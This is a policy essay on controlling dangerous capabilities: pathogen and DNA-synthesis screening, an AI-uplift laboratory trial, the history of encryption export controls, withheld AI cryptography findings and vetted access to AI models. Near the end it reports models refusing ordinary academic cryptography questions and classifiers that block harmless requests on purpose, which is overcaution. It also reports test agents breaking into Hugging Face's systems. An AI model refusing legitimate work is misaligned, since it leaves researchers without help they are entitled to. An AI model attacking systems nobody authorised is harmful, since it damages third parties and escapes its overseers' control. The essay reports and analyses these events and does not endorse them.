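In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a laboratory supply company. The company sent them, and became suspicious only because he kept asking why the delivery was taking so long. Having plague bacteria at home was not illegal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order.

Congress responded in 1996 by controlling shipments of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which US law calls select agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it extended the controls to anyone who keeps these agents.

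A laboratory must now register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture before it holds any of the roughly 60 select agents. It must state which agents it wants, where it will keep them and what work it plans, and it must accept inspections. A registration lasts up to three years.

Everyone who will have access also needs a security risk assessment by the FBI, which searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law excludes several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs and anyone a court has committed to a mental institution.

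The laboratory keeps an inventory of its stocks and a record of who had access to them and when. It needs permission to send a sample elsewhere, and it must report a theft or loss immediately.

The FBI's assessment is much like the background check for a gun licence, and it also misses dangerous people with clean records. But the police have to check millions of gun owners, most of whom they will never see again, whereas only thousands of people work with select agents, and they do so under supervision.

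The rules do slow research down. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, counted papers on anthrax and Ebola. They estimated that each American paper cost two to five times as much in research funding as before. Some of that rise may reflect the large increase in funding after 2001, which paid for buildings and equipment as well as papers.

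### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had spent two decades working on anthrax vaccines for the US Army, had sent the letters on his own. He killed himself in July 2008, when prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the case. The evidence included a genetic link between the spores in the letters and a flask that Ivins kept in his laboratory.

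At the FBI's request, the National Academies reviewed the science. In 2011 they reported that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. They concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. They did not assess the rest of the FBI's case, which included Ivins's unusual night hours in the laboratory. Some scientists and former colleagues still doubt that he did it.

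Whoever sent the letters probably had access to a laboratory's stock, because the spores belonged to a strain that researchers used. If the FBI was right that Ivins sent them, the attacker was an approved insider with a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. The risk assessment that Congress introduced afterwards would hardly have stopped him, since he had no criminal record and already held a security clearance. But a panel that later studied his psychiatric records found that they contained enough to justify denying him that clearance.

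Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous select agents have had to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and keep watching for warning signs afterwards. This guards against insiders better than a criminal records check does, but it depends on colleagues noticing that something is wrong and being willing to report it.

Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, which helped keep deaths to five. An insider who took a contagious virus might do more harm.

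### A rich cult with poor biologists

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that took an interest in nuclear weapons, also spent years trying to make biological ones. It had trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it was willing to kill large numbers of people. It worked on botulinum toxin from 1990 and later on anthrax, and it released what it had made in and around Tokyo several times, but nobody is known to have fallen ill.

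Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed cult members in prison for their 2011 report *Aum Shinrikyo*. They stress how much depended on practical knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside someone experienced and which the cult's biologists lacked. The lack of a dangerous sample may also have mattered. The anthrax the cult released in 1993 was a harmless strain used in vaccines, though it is not clear how hard the cult had tried to get another.

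The cult was much more successful with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, the year before its attack on the Tokyo subway. Its chief chemist was well trained, and it bought ingredients through front companies, much as Breivik bought fertiliser through his farm. It also didn't have to keep an organism alive. But it never made sarin on the scale it wanted, even though it built a plant to do so.

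Aum's failure with biological weapons is weak evidence that other terrorists would fail, because it is a single case. A group with one or two better biologists might have succeeded, and Aum could not order DNA online or ask an AI model what it was doing wrong.

### How a company screens an order for DNA

In 2002 American scientists reported that they had made live poliovirus from its genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus. Locking up and inventorying virus samples cannot prevent this. But most researchers buy their DNA from specialist companies, which can check orders before filling them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls synthesis the natural place for a safeguard, because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule.

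The industry started doing this itself. In 2009 several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Screening normally has four steps:

1. The company checks the customer. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) advises companies to establish who the customer is for every order, and to look harder at anyone who wants a "sequence of concern", meaning one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.
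2. Software compares the sequence with a database of sequences of concern.
3. If the software flags the order, a specialist examines it and may ask the customer what the DNA is for. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.
4. The company keeps a record, so that investigators can trace the DNA later.

The second step used the same list as the rules on samples. According to a notice on omb.report, the US government's 2024 framework counted a sequence as a "sequence of concern" if its closest match was an already regulated agent, unless the sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism. That exception keeps many harmless orders from being flagged, because dangerous microbes share much of their DNA with ordinary ones.

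A list of organisms works well for labelled samples but less well for DNA, because a sequence can contribute to disease whatever organism it comes from. From October 2026, the framework was therefore due to cover any sequence known to contribute to disease.

### Tests of the screening

In a test that became public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, placed orders that suppliers of synthetic DNA should have questioned, and most suppliers filled them. In 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Science* that the software that suppliers use to screen orders missed some dangerous proteins that people could design with AI tools. The makers had updated the software by the time the paper came out, and the new versions caught most of the designs but not all.

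The speed of the correction is encouraging. A software update can reach many companies within months, whereas regulators took decades to deal with some weaknesses in gun and chemical controls. But researchers have to find a weakness before it can be corrected, and an attacker who found one would not publish it.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening against lists will probably fail to detect AI-designed agents over time, and calls for software that can recognise dangers not on the lists. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in proteins designed with AI, so that a DNA company could tell where a design came from. The mark can only help with tools whose makers add it, and many biological AI tools are openly available for anyone to alter.

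### Who has to screen in December 2026

American screening rules have changed direction several times. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and President Biden then ordered that federal research funding depend on screening, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and in May he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the resulting framework. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) sent a letter asking whether they had done so.

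The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, use a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the earlier system relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. NIST will also run its own tests on suppliers, which might catch the kind of failure the MIT researchers found.

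The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their university. NTI expects the policy to be in full force in October 2027.

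Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a summary of an article in *Science*, that Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do the work. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules do not cover the many machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back but does not require it.

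In Europe the rules are weaker:

| | Position in December 2026 | Who is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Required for buyers with federal life sciences funding, in stages until October 2027 | Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and benchtop machines already sold |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | Any supplier or customer that chooses not to follow it |
| European Union | Part of a proposed biotechnology law | Suppliers have no EU-wide duty to screen unless the law passes |

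The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the country, but compliance is voluntary. In August, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that ministers were considering a law. The European Commission had included screening in its biotechnology proposal by January, according to ARI (2026), an American policy group. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares a screening law with voluntary guidance and with an American-style condition on research funding.

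American rules may still have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to the American market. This is plausible for large companies that sell to universities everywhere, but a supplier with no American customers lacks this incentive.

Careful DNA suppliers have the same commercial reason to want a law as careful chemical companies do. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that in June 2026 the heads of several American DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The AI companies also have an interest here, because better DNA screening would make a failure of their own safeguards less dangerous,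 but that doesn't make the request a bad one. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to write the regulations. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill so that the law covers every supplier.

### What 80% coverage would buy

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

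Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% of those would catch a dangerous one. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 72% chance of being refused. If he keeps trying, the simple model used above for chemical purchases puts his chance of success at 66% when one refusal in five leads the police to him, and at 28% when every refusal does.

These figures assume that the attacker does not know which suppliers are lax. Sentinel Bio also aims to keep enough uncertainty about suppliers' practices that a bad actor cannot easily tell which of them might let an order through. That aim is in tension with public testing, which would put pressure on poor suppliers by naming them.

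Getting the DNA is also only one part of the work. Aum failed at much later stages, so the value of screening depends partly on how many people could use the DNA if they got it.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives beginners this practical skill. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless.

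Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. It came out far lower than anyone had expected:

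| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The AI group did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups said YouTube helped them more than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use, and beginners could not easily spot the errors.

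With only nine successes, however, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Other measures favoured AI. In growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A pooled estimate made after the trial suggests that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, though the results are compatible with anything between 0.74 and 2.6.

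So AI in mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little, but it did not give them a virologist's skills. The more worrying result may be that 55% of those with only the internet managed to grow cells, a task experts had thought depended on learning from a mentor. About 6% of all participants completed the core tasks. If 6% of the 100 dangerous people in the earlier example could do the same, six of them would have the skill, rather than the 0.1 assumed there.

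That comparison is too pessimistic, because completing the trial's core tasks is much easier than making a weapon. The researchers provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project.

### Skill as a bottleneck

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and the evidence since then is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe a later analysis which argues that people overstate the need for hands-on skill, and which found that current models could accurately guide someone through recreating a live virus. They also cite a 2026 study in which beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. But EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute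 found models had improved at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

Accurate instructions do not guarantee a successful experiment. In the trial, models that had done well on written biology tests gave little help to people working in a laboratory. But wrong answers were one of the obstacles, and better models give fewer of them. Laboratory robots could remove another obstacle, though few lone attackers have one today. Chan and colleagues report that a robot following AI-written instructions assembled DNA correctly, and that a different system grew cells about as well as people do.

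Several AI developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Adding safeguards before the answer was clear was sensible, because a trial like Hong's takes months to run and longer to publish, and by then the companies have usually replaced the models tested.

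The benefit of help also depends on who receives it. Chan and colleagues expect a lone attacker to gain mainly information and problem-solving advice, while a group can combine the advice with money, equipment and more people. Aum, for example, might have gained a lot. An insider attacker, which the FBI believed Ivins was, would gain less because he would already have the skill.

The need for practical laboratory skill has probably done more than any rule to protect the world from biological attacks, though nobody planned this. No one controls who learns laboratory work the way a pharmacist controls who gets a drug, and universities teach it to as many students as they can. If AI models begin to supply the skill, the companies that run them could withhold it from some people, as they already try to do by vetting biologists before relaxing safeguards for them.

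Screening would have to improve to make up for any loss of this protection. Suppose AI doubled the number of dangerous people who could use the DNA they ordered. To keep the expected number of capable attackers the same, screening would have to halve the share who get their DNA, from 28% to 14% even in the best case above. Because every refusal in that case already leads to the police, suppliers could do this only by refusing 86% of dangerous orders instead of 72%. With 80% coverage, they could refuse at most 80%, even if the suppliers that screen never made a mistake.

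## Encryption software and withheld cryptographic findings

Encryption software is harder to contain than pathogens or uranium because it is only information. Anyone who has it can give away perfect copies at no cost, whereas a DNA company that refuses an order keeps a physical molecule from the customer. The US government nevertheless spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were withholding the details of weaknesses their AI models had found in encryption that people still use, which is a narrower kind of secrecy.

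### A weapon on the Munitions List

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the United States put it on the Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA breaks foreign codes, so it had good reason to want them to stay weak.

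Encryption only loosely fits the definition of a dangerous capability, because it doesn't injure anyone by itself. Officials worried that hostile governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to talk without anyone listening in.

By the early 1990s software companies wanted to sell encryption to everyone. In 1992 the US government agreed to quickly approve mass-market products for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used this method to find the key to a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser, in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Netscape's American version used 128-bit keys, which would have taken the same machines some 300 trillion trillion times as long.

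### PGP and the Clipper chip

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist in Colorado, thought ordinary people needed strong encryption. In June 1991 he released a free program, Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. Someone soon posted it on the internet, and it spread abroad. In 1993 the customs service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann for exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

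Convicting Phil Zimmermann of exporting PGP, his encryption program, would not have undone its spread abroad. By September 1992, volunteers in the Netherlands and New Zealand had released an improved version. The export rules also exempted printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

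The Clinton administration wanted people to have strong encryption without losing the government's ability to listen. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Private buyers did not have to use the chip, and few, especially abroad, wanted a phone to which the US government held a key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access, and by 1996 the project had ended.

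### Code as speech

In 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. The department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring permission to publish. A federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, agreed with him in 1996. An appeals court agreed in 1999, by two votes to one, partly because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no proper way to challenge a refusal.

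Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the government's rules, although people often cite it as proof that the government can't restrict code. The appeals court had withdrawn its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. In a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court did hold in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

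Even protected speech can face limits. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Phil Karn, an engineer, also lost in court after the State Department let him export a textbook containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code on it. That distinction could not contain the code, since anyone abroad could buy the book and type in the code.

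### The government gives way

At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from State Department to Commerce Department control. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods. For two years, companies could export encryption with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed that 56-bit keys were no longer safe by building a machine for under $250,000 that found one in less than three days.

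In January 2000 the government gave up most of the controls. Companies could sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad after a single review, and anyone could publish source code online if they notified officials.

Several of the argument's assumptions failed at once. Coverage was poor because the United States could not license foreign suppliers. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Containment had failed within months of PGP's release. The controls also blocked a huge number of legitimate users, since every bank, online shop and customer needed encryption and very few were spies or terrorists. Under Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff, only an enormous harm per misuse could have justified blocking so many legitimate users, and the misusers with the most to hide could get strong encryption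 anyway.

### Weak versions that outlived the rules

Companies had built the weakened export versions into their products, and many never removed them. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker who could interfere with a connection force it to use export-grade encryption. More than a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable to FREAK, including the NSA's. Breaking one of the old keys cost around $100 in rented computing time.

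There is little public evidence that criminals made much use of either flaw, so the damage may have been small. But the controls, which were meant to weaken only foreigners' encryption, still left Americans exposed 15 years after they ended.

### The case that the controls worked

A defender of the controls could reply that the controls never needed to stop everyone. An intelligence agency benefits if most of its targets use weak encryption, even if a few experts use PGP. Most people take whatever protection comes with their software, and for years foreigners got a browser whose encryption a determined government could break. On this view, the controls made the NSA's eavesdropping easier for most of a decade. Nobody outside the agencies can say what the NSA learned, because successful interceptions stay secret.

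This is the best defence of the policy, and it is probably partly right, but it is hard to tell how much of the delay the controls caused. Encryption was also difficult to use. In a 1999 study, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with PGP, and only four managed it. Americans could use strong encryption throughout the 1990s, yet most of the web stayed unencrypted in the United States too. Most pages loaded in Firefox were unencrypted until about 2017, long after the controls had gone.

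The defence also works only for intelligence gathering. A restriction on catastrophic weapons cannot afford to let the experts through.

### What the companies withheld in 2026

The 1990s controls restricted encryption itself, whereas the companies are now withholding ways to break it. Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and a faster way to solve one of these problems can weaken every product that relies on that problem.

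Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which NIST approved to withstand future quantum computers and which use different mathematics.

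The order of the announcements confused the public. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum algorithms. Two days later the NSA urged the owners of the most sensitive US networks to move to post-quantum encryption at once, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries about systems in use. Many people assumed that the two announcements concerned the same discovery. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the lack of detail allowed rumours to spread that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. The price of Bitcoin plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by the end of the week a US official was saying people did not need to hoard food.

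Anthropic publishes some of what its models find. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from July, describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher, neither of which put any working system at risk. The company seems to publish attacks that nobody can use yet and to withhold those that someone might. That policy is sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone could use a withheld attack. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code, while subtler results often need expert review. For the withheld discovery, the public has to rely on the few people who have been briefed. One of them, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that it was new and valid, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms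 new encryption threat*.

### A secret that only has to last a while

The export controls were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners for as long as the NSA wanted to read foreign messages, so they had no natural end and every leak was a permanent loss. The companies' secret is meant to provide what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. It needs to last only until people stop using the weak algorithms, because a way to break them would then be of little use against new messages.

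Security researchers routinely withhold details of ordinary software flaws while fixes are prepared and installed. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Suppliers prepared a fix in secret and released it together on 8 July, and Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw a month later. Another researcher correctly guessed the flaw and posted his explanation after 13 days. The secrecy still gave suppliers time to write the fix and many network operators a chance to install it.

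Replacing encryption takes much longer than installing a fix. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and in critical ones earlier. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and the National Cyber Security Centre did not change it after the discovery. Whitehouse says about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. But the remaining work includes old equipment that is hard to update, and the NSA has warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

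### How the secret could fail

Someone else could make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third capable laboratory could do the same. Some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. The table shows the chance that nobody else makes the discovery before each deadline, counting from January 2027, for three assumed rates of rediscovery.

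| Chance of rediscovery in each three months | Secret lasts until mid-2027 | Secret lasts until the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 61% |
| 10% | 81% | 19% |
| 30% | 49% | 0.3% |

The real rate is unknown and will probably rise as models improve, so the later deadline is probably riskier than it appears here. Secrecy therefore has a fair chance of protecting organisations that move within months, but a poor chance of protecting those that wait until 2030. A foreign government that made the discovery would have no reason to announce it, so secrecy could fail without anyone in the West knowing.

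Theft is another danger, because a finding is even easier to copy than a model file. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the findings, and that the companies are responsible for their own security. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. But people in at least two governments and several companies now know something about the discovery, and any of these insiders could leak it.

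A warning to stop using certain algorithms also reveals part of the secret, because readers can guess that those algorithms are the weak ones. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records one such inference by Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library. From the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance, he inferred that the attack probably works on ordinary computers against a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. He may be wrong, but a hostile government can make the same inference and put its mathematicians to work on it.

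Defenders need those hints just as much. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST has named no algorithms and that the experts who know more have, as he understands it, promised to stay silent. Organisations with many systems therefore cannot tell which to replace first. Soghoian expects a rushed migration to cost more than a planned one and to take some important systems down. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That is good advice about rumours, but it helps less once the government has told everyone to hurry.

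Even if a finding stayed secret until every system had moved to new encryption, messages already recorded under the old encryption would remain vulnerable. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. To protect a medical record or the name of a spy, the finding would have to stay secret for as long as the information matters, which could be decades.

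If the mathematics does get out, the need for computing power still gives some protection. According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing. Whitehouse likewise expects the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and does not think criminals will be able to exploit it. Someone with the mathematics but not the computing power would be like the young physicists who could design a nuclear weapon but had no plutonium. This protection will weaken because computing gets cheaper and mathematicians improve on each other's attacks, as it had for 56-bit keys by 1998.

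### From withholding a finding to restricting research

Keeping one finding secret for a while is much easier to justify than stopping people from looking for others, yet the NSA may want to do both. Reuters' sources say it is considering requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, seeing significant findings first, and limiting what commercial AI users can do. They also say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the NSA's request. VandeHei also reports the request but could not establish that every company complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that by 8 December the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause.

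Lasting limits on research would have the same weaknesses as the export controls. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that attempts to break encryption make it stronger. The companies cite her essay to support the point that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Castro (2026) adds in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that Americans would be more exposed if researchers could not look for flaws.

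These critics are right that a pause cannot keep discoveries from other countries for long. A short pause could still make sense if each new finding would put more systems at risk before anyone could replace them. But defenders would also stop learning which systems to replace while their rivals kept looking. According to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic has already lost nearly two months to the pause, which by some estimates is most of the lead over China.

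The companies' position is not entirely consistent, since they oppose slowing research but are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) that models now refuse to answer ordinary academic questions from his colleagues that they would have answered weeks earlier, and that Anthropic announced sweeping new restrictions as he was writing. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears the NSA could get the control over independent research that it has sought at various times for half a century.

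The law might not prevent this. If the government required academics to get permission before publishing, they could sue as Bernstein did, and they would have a strong argument. But the First Amendment restrains only the government, so a company may decide what its model will help with. A pause that companies accept voluntarily may never come before a judge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the government is right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

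The NSA also has mixed incentives. It has to protect American systems, but a weakness that few others know about helps it read foreign messages for as long as foreigners use the old algorithms. It therefore has a reason to keep the weakness secret for longer than defenders need. Publishing a date for releasing the methods would limit this temptation, but Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement included no date.

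## Verified access to AI models for security and biology work

An AI company can keep one cryptographic finding secret without losing much, but it loses customers if it keeps a whole model off the market. So in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began selling their most capable models to the public while reserving some capabilities for people and organisations they had vetted. The public and vetted customers often use the same model, and only the safeguards differ.

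### From Glasswing to Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a group of companies would get the model early to prepare their defences. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) says the project was meant to give organisations that secure the world's most critical software time to fix flaws before similar models reached malicious users. This is an example of Toner's adaptation buffer, since the restriction was meant to be temporary and its value depended on how many flaws the organisations fixed.

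By June, another 150 organisations in fields such as power and healthcare were joining, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). That is still a tiny share of those with software to protect. A week later, Anthropic released the next version under two names: Claude Fable 5, with strict safeguards, for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with looser ones, for approved users. The US government suspended both that month, then let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported.

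When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as risky, an older and weaker model answers it. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. European shops similarly sell the public weaker versions of some chemicals, and customers with ordinary needs lose less from this than from being refused.

Anthropic later published the four kinds of security request that the classifiers try to tell apart:

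| Category | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses | Blocked until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Often allowed, though a large fraction is blocked |
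| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw | Allowed, apart from mistakes |

Verified access exists mainly for the cases in the second row. A security firm hired to test a bank's defences does much the same things as a thief. Anthropic says the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", neither of which a classifier can determine from the request alone.

The classifiers also block many harmless requests on purpose, because a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin". Widening it catches more attackers but also blocks more legitimate requests from defenders.

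Anthropic applied a narrower rule to vulnerabilities. It tried to stop Fable 5 from finding only those flaws that other widely available models could not find. This makes sense because an attacker who was refused help with an easier flaw could find it with another model, while a defender who was refused might leave it unfixed. The rule has to loosen as other models improve. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the next version could look for vulnerabilities more freely, though it still would not write exploits, code that takes advantage of them. The new safeguards also blocked 60% fewer harmless security requests.

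### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI also restricted a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders at the end of April, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter for software security staff. In August it reorganised its security programme, Daybreak, into two levels. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software, while Daybreak Red adds more advanced defence and some offensive work.

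OpenAI had to be stricter with its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra was its first model to reach this level. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. A small group of testers would get access for advanced security work first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue.

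Vetting customers addresses only one of the two dangers OpenAI describes. The other is that the model attacks something nobody told it to attack. Agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Vetting customers doesn't prevent that, so OpenAI also monitors what Astra does and stops tasks that look unauthorised.

### Twelve attempts, twelve break-ins

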